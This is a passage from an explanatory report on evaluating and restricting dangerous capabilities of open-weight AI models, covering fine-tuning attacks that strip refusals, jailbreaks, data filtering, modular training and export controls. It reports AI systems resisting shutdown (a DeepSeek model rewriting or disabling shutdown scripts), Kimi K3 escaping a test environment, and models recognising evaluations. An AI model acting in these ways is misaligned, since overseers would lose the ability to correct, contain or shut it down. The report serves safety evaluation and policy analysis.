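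6. Someone decides whether to publish, delay or withhold the model. The decision may also depend on things outside the model, such as how hard it is to get the materials for a weapon.

The threshold in this example concerns what a person could do with the model, but the tasks usually measure what the model can do by itself, so testers have to use judgement to infer one from the other. In October 2026, the company Scale AI and the US government's testing centre released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Officials can't tell from that figure whether a novice could now make something dangerous.

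### Why open-weight models need a harder test

程 reports that when DeepSeek evaluates a model, it asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. A developer can rely heavily on the answer about safeguards for a hosted model, but only a little for an open-weight one.

The US testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, added that people who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust.

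Testers have to switch off the filters and retrain the model as an attacker might. If they skip the retraining, they can mistake refusal for inability, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets the same score as one that can't answer it.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did both before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers of recent open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become if an attacker retrained it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a similar model from scratch.

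They first trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks, and gave it tools. They did not test for self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), where they thought the model was far from the High threshold.

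The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High in both areas, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

Retraining raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero and the retrained one beat the rough baseline for human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks, by one point. On further tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Overall, it was slightly ahead of the other open-weight models.

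Retraining barely helped with cyberattacks. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on hacking exercises, and every model scored zero in the simulated networks unless it got hints. The retrained model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. This fits the argument that cyber ability depends on general ability, and suggests that the same retraining could achieve more with a better model. GLM-5.3, published a year later, was far stronger before any retraining.

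Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it. Some of their choices made this conclusion more cautious. For example, they did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss would add.

Other choices made gpt-oss look safer. The testers used limited training data and simple tools, and they did not teach the model the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training. The comparison with o3 also matters because, in July 2025, OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model about as good as o3 may therefore not have been far below the threshold.

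*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, makes a similar comparison. It rates the model's chemical weapons risk as "Limited", partly because the model knows about as much chemistry as other open-weight models. That comparison is less reassuring if testers have underestimated those other models. Wallace and colleagues recommended also looking at absolute risk, since small increases in risk can add up.

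### Novices in a laboratory

None of this measured whether a person could do more with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

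Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), and they did so about six days sooner on average. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

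Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

This is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not let most novices carry out the work unaided, since about 95 percent of those who had them failed. It is weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

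Even if AI had doubled the odds, the trial would therefore have found no significant effect 64 percent of the time. If AI had no effect, that figure would be about 95 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. So the null result is only about 1.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds.

The trial also doesn't show that later models are safe. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of those with access never gave a model a photograph of their work. People will get better at using AI, and developers have since built specialised biology tools that make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case.

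Trials like this are also slow. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, the newest models were already a generation ahead of those tested. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, but a developer that waited for a similar trial of each model would delay each release by months.

### Outside tests of open-weight models

Outsiders have mostly used faster tests. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change the findings, which came out on 25 November 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails (safeguards added around the model) and compared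 it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier version of the DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought the model might help people solve laboratory problems.

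Its safeguards were less reassuring. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. In tests of whether the model would let people switch it off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them.

Concordia AI tested the model through DeepSeek's API and could see only its answers. The assessment therefore covers the model's behavior with its guardrails switched off, but not after retraining by an attacker, which a proper open-weight test would also cover. DeepSeek had already released this version in August, so the findings could influence only its next release.

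The British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Moonshot launched the hosted model on 16 July 2026, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights.

The testers used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The American models could run code of their choosing on the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 could in none. The testers disabled the American models' safeguards to make the comparison fair. Kimi K3's safeguards made little difference, since they did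 not stop it from attempting attacks.

A week was enough for a useful comparison but not for a thorough test. TechInformed reports that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the agencies could run, and that the agencies based their overall estimate on ExploitBench alone. A score for writing attacks also doesn't measure loss of control, and Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

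CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 came later in the process and ended after anyone could get a copy of the model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. CAISI found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February.

The American centre has since stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Like DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai have hired outside assessors, so the public will probably learn more from tests that developers choose to commission.

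### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

What people can do with a model changes after release, even though its weights stay the same. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75 percent of them. They thought this would deter someone attacking a live system, where every failed attempt risks discovery. But a well-funded attacker who searched published source code for flaws could afford that many attempts, and cheaper computing would let more people do the same. Better software for directing the model could also reduce the number of attempts needed.

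Tests also become less reliable as their questions spread. Scale AI's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why the company keeps DualChem's questions private. Nvidia and Microsoft instead released their model-testing tools, Model Risk Bench, on GitHub in December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Small developers can use public tests without asking for access, but those tests will overstate the capability of a model that has memorised the answers and the safety of one that has learned to refuse the published requests.

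Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found this ability in leading Chinese and Western models. Concordia AI often saw it in tests of shutdown resistance, so its figure of 40 percent is among its least certain. A model might behave better because it expects an evaluation, or worse because it treats the situation as fiction.

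Small changes in a prompt's wording can also greatly change test results. Fangcun AI, another Chinese group, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without funding from the company. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when told to allow the shutdown. Testers who used only the second wording would rarely have seen this behavior.

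Retraining can help with misuse tests because it can bring out knowledge that doesn't show up in a model's answers. It helps less with tests for loss of control, because it changes the behaviour that testers want to measure.

### The cost of mistakes

Even an accurate test makes many mistakes when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous and that the test is right 90 percent of the time about both dangerous and safe ones. On average, the results would be:

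| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Safe | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

About a third of the flagged models (4.5 of 14) are dangerous, so open-model developers could fairly complain that most of the models held back are harmless. Among the models that pass, about 1 in 170 is dangerous.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of each mistake. Call the cost of withholding a safe model F and the cost of publishing a dangerous one M. For every 100 models, on average:

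- publishing everything costs 5M
- withholding everything costs 95F
- following the test costs 0.5M + 9.5F

Following the test is better than publishing everything if M is more than about 2.1 times F, and better than withholding everything if M is less than 171 times F. Above that upper limit, even a model that passes is too risky to publish, so the same reasoning supports restricting all models.

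Irreversible release can push M past that limit. Suppose a dangerous model does 10F of harm each month that people can use it. If the developer hosts the model, discovers the problem and withdraws it after two months, M is 20F and the developer should follow the test. If the weights are public and society needs two years to build adequate defences, M is 240F and the same test is no longer good enough.

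A better test raises the limit. If it caught 99 percent of dangerous models and still wrongly flagged 9.5 safe ones, it would miss only 0.05 dangerous models per 100 tested, and following it would be better than withholding everything as long as M was below 1,710F. Testers could also give the 14 flagged models a slower second examination, which would clear many of the safe ones for release without delaying the other 86.

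These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure how often a test misses dangerous models, testers need models they know are dangerous from evidence other than the test. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face provide this evidence for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the equivalent evidence would be an attack, so testers may not learn how accurate their tests are until one has failed.

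## Whether a dangerous capability can be separated from the useful ones

A developer whose model turns out to be dangerous could withhold all of it, remove the dangerous capability and publish the rest, or keep the capability and choose who may use it. Only removing the capability from the weights can still work after open release, because filters and customer checks stay on the developer's servers.

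### Removing a capability after training

Removing a capability from a finished model would be the cheapest option, and researchers have tried to do this with methods called unlearning. The developer trains the model a little further to make it worse at the unwanted subject while keeping it as good at everything else. In circuit breaking, one of the strongest versions, the model is trained so that its internal activity becomes scrambled whenever it processes text on that subject.

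However, the knowledge seems to remain in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Attackers don't even need dangerous material. Circuit breaking, one of these methods, soon stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text.

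In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack and adjusts the weights so that the next attack is less effective. This takes a lot of computing. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test one prominent version because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They did test a version that needs less computing, which simulates attacks by disturbing the model's internal activity. Combined with circuit breaking, it did about as well overall as circuit breaking alone.

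### Leaving the material out of the training data

A developer can also remove documents on the dangerous subject from the training data before training, so that the model never learns what they contain. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tried this on biology. They had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. Their program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms.

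In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document the program had flagged, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Anyone can get 46 percent of these questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the ones that other models could guess without seeing the question. On a harder version, in which the models did not see the answers side by side, the filtered models did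 no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and common sense.

Filtering and circuit breaking turned out to have different weaknesses:

| Test | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without help | Poor answers | Poor answers |
| Retraining on unrelated text | Still poor answers | Protection soon fails |
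| Retraining on biology papers | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way more than ten times sooner |
| A passage with the answer in the prompt | Good answers | Poor answers |
| Retraining and a passage together | Good answers | Good answers |

A filtered model with circuit breaking added resisted some attacks better than a model with either defence alone, but it also failed when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained it and gave it a helpful passage.

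The longest attacks used 305 million tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, that is about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model. So filtering is much stronger than unlearning, but overcoming it still takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, since the questions and documents they relied on had cost their makers more than $200,000. A later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100.

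The failure with supplied passages may matter more in practice, because exploiting it takes no retraining. A filtered model can use facts it never learned if it can search the web or if a user pastes in a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is true of a single fact, but less true when a model can read fifty papers and work out how they fit together. Models have become much better at this since 2025.

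Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and sometimes got models that were easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests can emerge without depending on any particular document. If they are right, filtering might keep some biological knowledge out of a model but would do little about loss of control, since a model doesn't need rare facts to deceive its developer.

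### How precisely a filter can cut

Discarding 8 percent of all documents to remove a narrow subject also loses a lot of harmless science. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead and keeps the rest of each document. A classifier marks the tokens that belong to the unwanted subject, and during training the model either learns nothing from them or gets a blank in their place. This also filters out small amounts of dangerous material in otherwise harmless pages, which models can learn from. An early OpenAI model, for example, picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages.

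Rathi and Radford lacked the computing power to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects.

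They also found that models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, contrary to the common worry that a model has to know about a danger to recognise and refuse it.

These results are encouraging for a red zone, because medicine and biology overlap heavily. But a medical exam mostly tests recall, and passing it doesn't require reading thousands of lines of unfamiliar code. Even if a small model can't recall a drug's side effects, we still know little about whether a large one could work them out.

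### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers of specialised biology models already filter the training data of models they publish. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. Its developers did not want an open model to spread "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses" (original paper, quoted in Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and at predictions about them.

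Black and colleagues tested how well this would hold up once anyone could retrain the model. They fine-tuned a medium-sized version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. Then they tested how well it could predict which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies, although that virus was in neither the original training data nor the fine-tuning data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than guessing and the retrained one scored 0.59.

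The retraining restored a little ability. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8, so the retrained Evo 2 added little to what already existed. On 12 other viruses that Black and colleagues had held back, the retrained model's predictions improved, but not significantly more than those of a version retrained on viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested prediction but not the design of new sequences, and they had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once, which may have weakened the model.

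Retraining may not always be necessary. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined the model's internal activity as well as its answers, and found that this activity could already be used to predict some properties of the excluded viruses. A filtered model could therefore pass a test of its answers and still contain useful information about those viruses.

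Nobody trained a version of Evo 2 without the filter, so none of this shows how good that version would have been. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained matching pairs of protein models and removed all viral proteins from the training data of one model in each pair. These models are smaller than Evo 2's largest version.

As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones got better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered ones improved 99 percent as much on non-viral proteins but only 36 percent as much on viral ones. So the filter was selective, and it was more effective in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and doing this for the largest model cost only $47 to $79. Protein sequences are mostly public, so attackers wouldn't face the data costs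 that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would stop them.

The cost of recovery rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Three billion parameters is too small a scale to tell how fast the cost would rise. Even if recovery cost a thousand times as much, the total would be less than $80,000, which a government could afford, though a student could not.

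GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filters slow or deter attackers but do not block them. Retraining has traditionally taken time, skill and money, and AI models that write code can now supply some of the skill. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well. They found that their models needed sequences from a family of viruses to perform well on that family and could not generalise from other families. Restricting new data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore help, but it would not affect sequences that are already published.

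### Putting a capability in a removable part

Filtering gives everyone the weaker model, including vaccine researchers who need the missing knowledge. A developer could train one model for them and another for the public, but each would need a separate, expensive training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues describe a way to get both models from one run. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

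The method adds several small modules to each layer of an ordinary model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training program reaches a text on virology, it switches on the virology module alongside the main model. It always updates the module on that text but updates the main model only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

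Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data. Filtering would have taken five training runs to produce the five versions they compared. With four modules, a developer can make 16 combinations, such as a model with virology but no cybersecurity. The modules added at most 10 percent to the active parameters in the layers that contained them, and the main model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one.

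The method may also cope better with mistakes in sorting the data. When Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled, filtering became much less effective, because the unlabelled virology went into the main model with everything else. A filtered model then did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 85 percent of its training. With modules, that figure fell to 60 percent. (That is better, but it is a long way from ignorance.)

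A developer could release the weights openly without the sensitive modules and keep the full model on its own servers. People who downloaded the weights could not reactivate the missing modules, but they could try to teach the model the same things again. Roland and colleagues tested this with only about half a million tokens of retraining, about 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The model resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data, but Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data would recover some of the lost ability.

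The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that the separation improved with size. They do not know whether it would keep improving in frontier models, or how further training to follow instructions would affect it. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with them. They warn that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that can separate them.

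### Why biology may be easier than cyberattack

That warning applies most strongly to software. It applies less to biology, because much of what a weapon-maker would need to know about a virus comes from experiments. A model can't work out from general intelligence alone which mutation makes a particular virus more infectious. Somebody had to discover that in a laboratory and write it down, so a developer can look for those documents and leave them out of the training data.

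Software flaws are different because the evidence is in the code itself. A model that is good at reading code can find a missing check on input length in a program it has never seen. The user normally supplies the code, and filtering failed as a safeguard for O'Brien and colleagues' models in the same situation, when the prompt contained the information they lacked. To stop a model from finding flaws, a developer would have to make it worse at reading code, which would also make it worse at fixing flaws.

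The experiments on modules don't contradict this. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on security research papers, while the main model kept learning from ordinary program code. They showed that deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but they did not test whether it also made the model worse at breaking into computer systems.

Later steps of an attack may be easier to separate. Turning a flaw into a working attack and moving through a network unnoticed both take specialised techniques. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, it was far worse than the American models at exploiting flaws, although it was a strong general model. A developer could leave out material on exploitation and keep what a programmer needs to find and repair a flaw. But defenders write exploits too, for example to prove that a flaw is serious enough to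 fix first. And Z.ai says GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected, which suggests that a model can pick up some of these techniques as it gets better at programming.

Dangerous and useful capabilities don't separate perfectly in biology either. Black and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines, especially in an epidemic, when speed matters most. Troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure is also a general skill, so filtering could remove the most dangerous facts and leave a model that is still good at helping with laboratory work.

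In November 2026, the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot said they had made this kind of cut to the cyber abilities of their models Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson write that recent models from these companies and Alibaba are weaker at attack and better at defence, but they cite no independent test of Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

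The companies also had a reason to make the claim, because China had just proposed its export ban on AI attack tools. An outside tester could check the claim by comparing Hy4 with similar models on repairing and exploiting flaws. The tester could then retrain Hy4 on cyber tasks to see how quickly the offensive ability came back. If the ability returned after a few hundred training steps, Tencent would have hidden it rather than removed it.

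### Choosing who gets the full model

A developer that hosts its model can leave the capability in and decide who may use it. Vetting users is better suited than filtering to preventing cyberattacks, because it draws on information that isn't in the prompt. A request to find flaws in a hospital's software looks the same whether it comes from the hospital's security team or a criminal, but the developer can find out who is asking.

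Anthropic does this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI does it with GPT-6 Cyber. Ding and Anderson add that Anthropic and the US government have let a chosen group of organisations test the cyber abilities of Anthropic's most advanced systems.

The methods for separating capabilities inside the weights could make such programmes more precise. A company could run Roland and colleagues' model with the virology module switched on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of training the model on filtered data and giving trusted users a version connected to a database of the missing knowledge. The filtered model can still use facts in its prompt, which would be an advantage here because the developer controls the database.

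Vetting creates problems however well the model works. A vetted customer can still misuse the model or have its password stolen, and defenders who haven't applied in advance may need help at once, as Hugging Face did in July. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that this kind of control makes private companies judge their users' intentions, though the companies' commercial interests may differ from the public's.

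Everyone outside the programme gets a version with stronger safeguards, so the arrangement relies heavily on them. In June 2026, the US government decided that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sold one model in two versions with different safeguards: Claude Fable 5, for consumers, and Claude Mythos 5. Shortly after the launch, a researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak that got past Fable's cyber safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding on to the government, according to Reddie.

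On 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from both models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours.

Anthropic and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, disagreed about what the Amazon researcher had found. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration had issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had found only a few minor flaws. It said the government already knew about these flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

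Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, objected that the disputed behaviour was defensive work. If Fable only pointed out known flaws, the government had shut down a model for doing something defenders need. If it also produced working attacks on systems still in use, Sacks had a much better case. The order did not settle which of these Fable had done, and Rozenshtein called the facts contested.

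Anthropic's claim about other models is also an argument about marginal risk. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable protected nobody from them. But a jailbreak that works on one request may work on others, so the flaws the researcher happened to find are weak evidence of the worst Fable could do.

By the end of the evening, nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable, which is the best argument for hosting dangerous models. However, the government chose a poor criterion for restricting access, because nationality is a weak indicator of whether someone is planning a cyberattack. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable while a hospital in Canada lost it.

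Reddie's broader criticism is that no developer can yet make a useful frontier model that is impossible to jailbreak, so a government that demands one will end up with no public frontier models. He would accept imperfect safeguards and add vetting, monitoring and government oversight to make attacks harder. That is a sensible aim, but someone would still have to decide how serious a jailbreak has to be before a model must go offline.

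Anthropic was in an awkward position to object, since Amodei had argued that month for a government power to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein notes that he had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to blacklist the company. At first the government reportedly had no plans to treat similar models the same way. By 1 July, though, it had extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*

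### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which it had never enforced against access to an AI model. Under the Export Administration Regulations, it can tell a company by letter that a particular item now needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

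It used the rule on "deemed exports" to cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. So the legal question was whether Anthropic releases its technology to people by letting them use a model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that it is. A user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied.

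The government could argue that access to Fable gives away some of the technology if a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers (distillation). The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. People can do this with a lot of work, but the rule on deemed exports still doesn't cover that version. Distillation seems closer to a transfer of technology than this comparison suggests, because a developer can automate it on a large scale, but the rule as written favours Anthropic.

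Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop certain items, including tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build such a tool might count. The government could then restrict dangerous outputs without restricting the model. But this reading doesn't fit the department's letter, which named the two models and no particular outputs.

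The order also covered every foreigner, although the regulation it cited deals only with military intelligence in a set group of countries, including Russia and China. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

Export law applies more easily to a model's weights than to access to the model, because the weights are the technology itself. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have affected only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak. The regulations also exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely. Export law is therefore an awkward tool for a red zone, because it may not cover people who use a hosted model and can restrict an open-weight model only before publication.

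The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. By 1 July, Graylin and Rosenwasser were writing that the Commerce Department had reversed the ban on Fable. The government therefore restored selected organisations' access to Mythos before it restored the public's access to Fable, which suggests that it trusted a list of approved users more than it trusted Anthropic's filters.

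Lutnick wrote in his letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners, but he didn't say what would count as appropriate for the next model. The department also kept its reading of the law. The letter waived the licence for "deemed exports" of Mythos to the listed organisations, which assumes that letting a foreigner use the model is an export.

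## Whether many independent reviewers find and fix the flaws

A single researcher at Amazon found the jailbreak in Fable. People who favour open weights argue that thousands of outsiders, free to examine a model's weights, would find far more flaws and make models safer. Howard asked his readers how much safer they would feel if leading experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons, rather than a handful of people at one company, could study AI safety with full access to models and share their work.

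The argument comes from software. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a 1997 essay by the programmer Eric Raymond, describes how volunteers around the world built Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. Raymond explained its success with what he called Linus's law, after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people test a program and work on it, someone will soon notice almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds told him that the person who notices a problem is usually not the one who sees how to fix it.

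There is some simple mathematics behind this. If each reviewer has a probability p of noticing a flaw and they all work independently, the chance that at least one of n reviewers notices it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reviewer has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, ten reviewers have a 65 percent chance of finding it and fifty have a 99.5 percent chance. People who never open the file don't improve these odds. But reviewers who have the same training or run the same tool tend to miss the same flaws, so fifty of them may be little better than ten.

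Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself, either. For Raymond's law to make people safer, five things have to happen:

1. People are able to look.
2. Enough skilled people do look.
3. They report what they find.
4. Someone fixes it.
5. Users install the fix.

### The record in software

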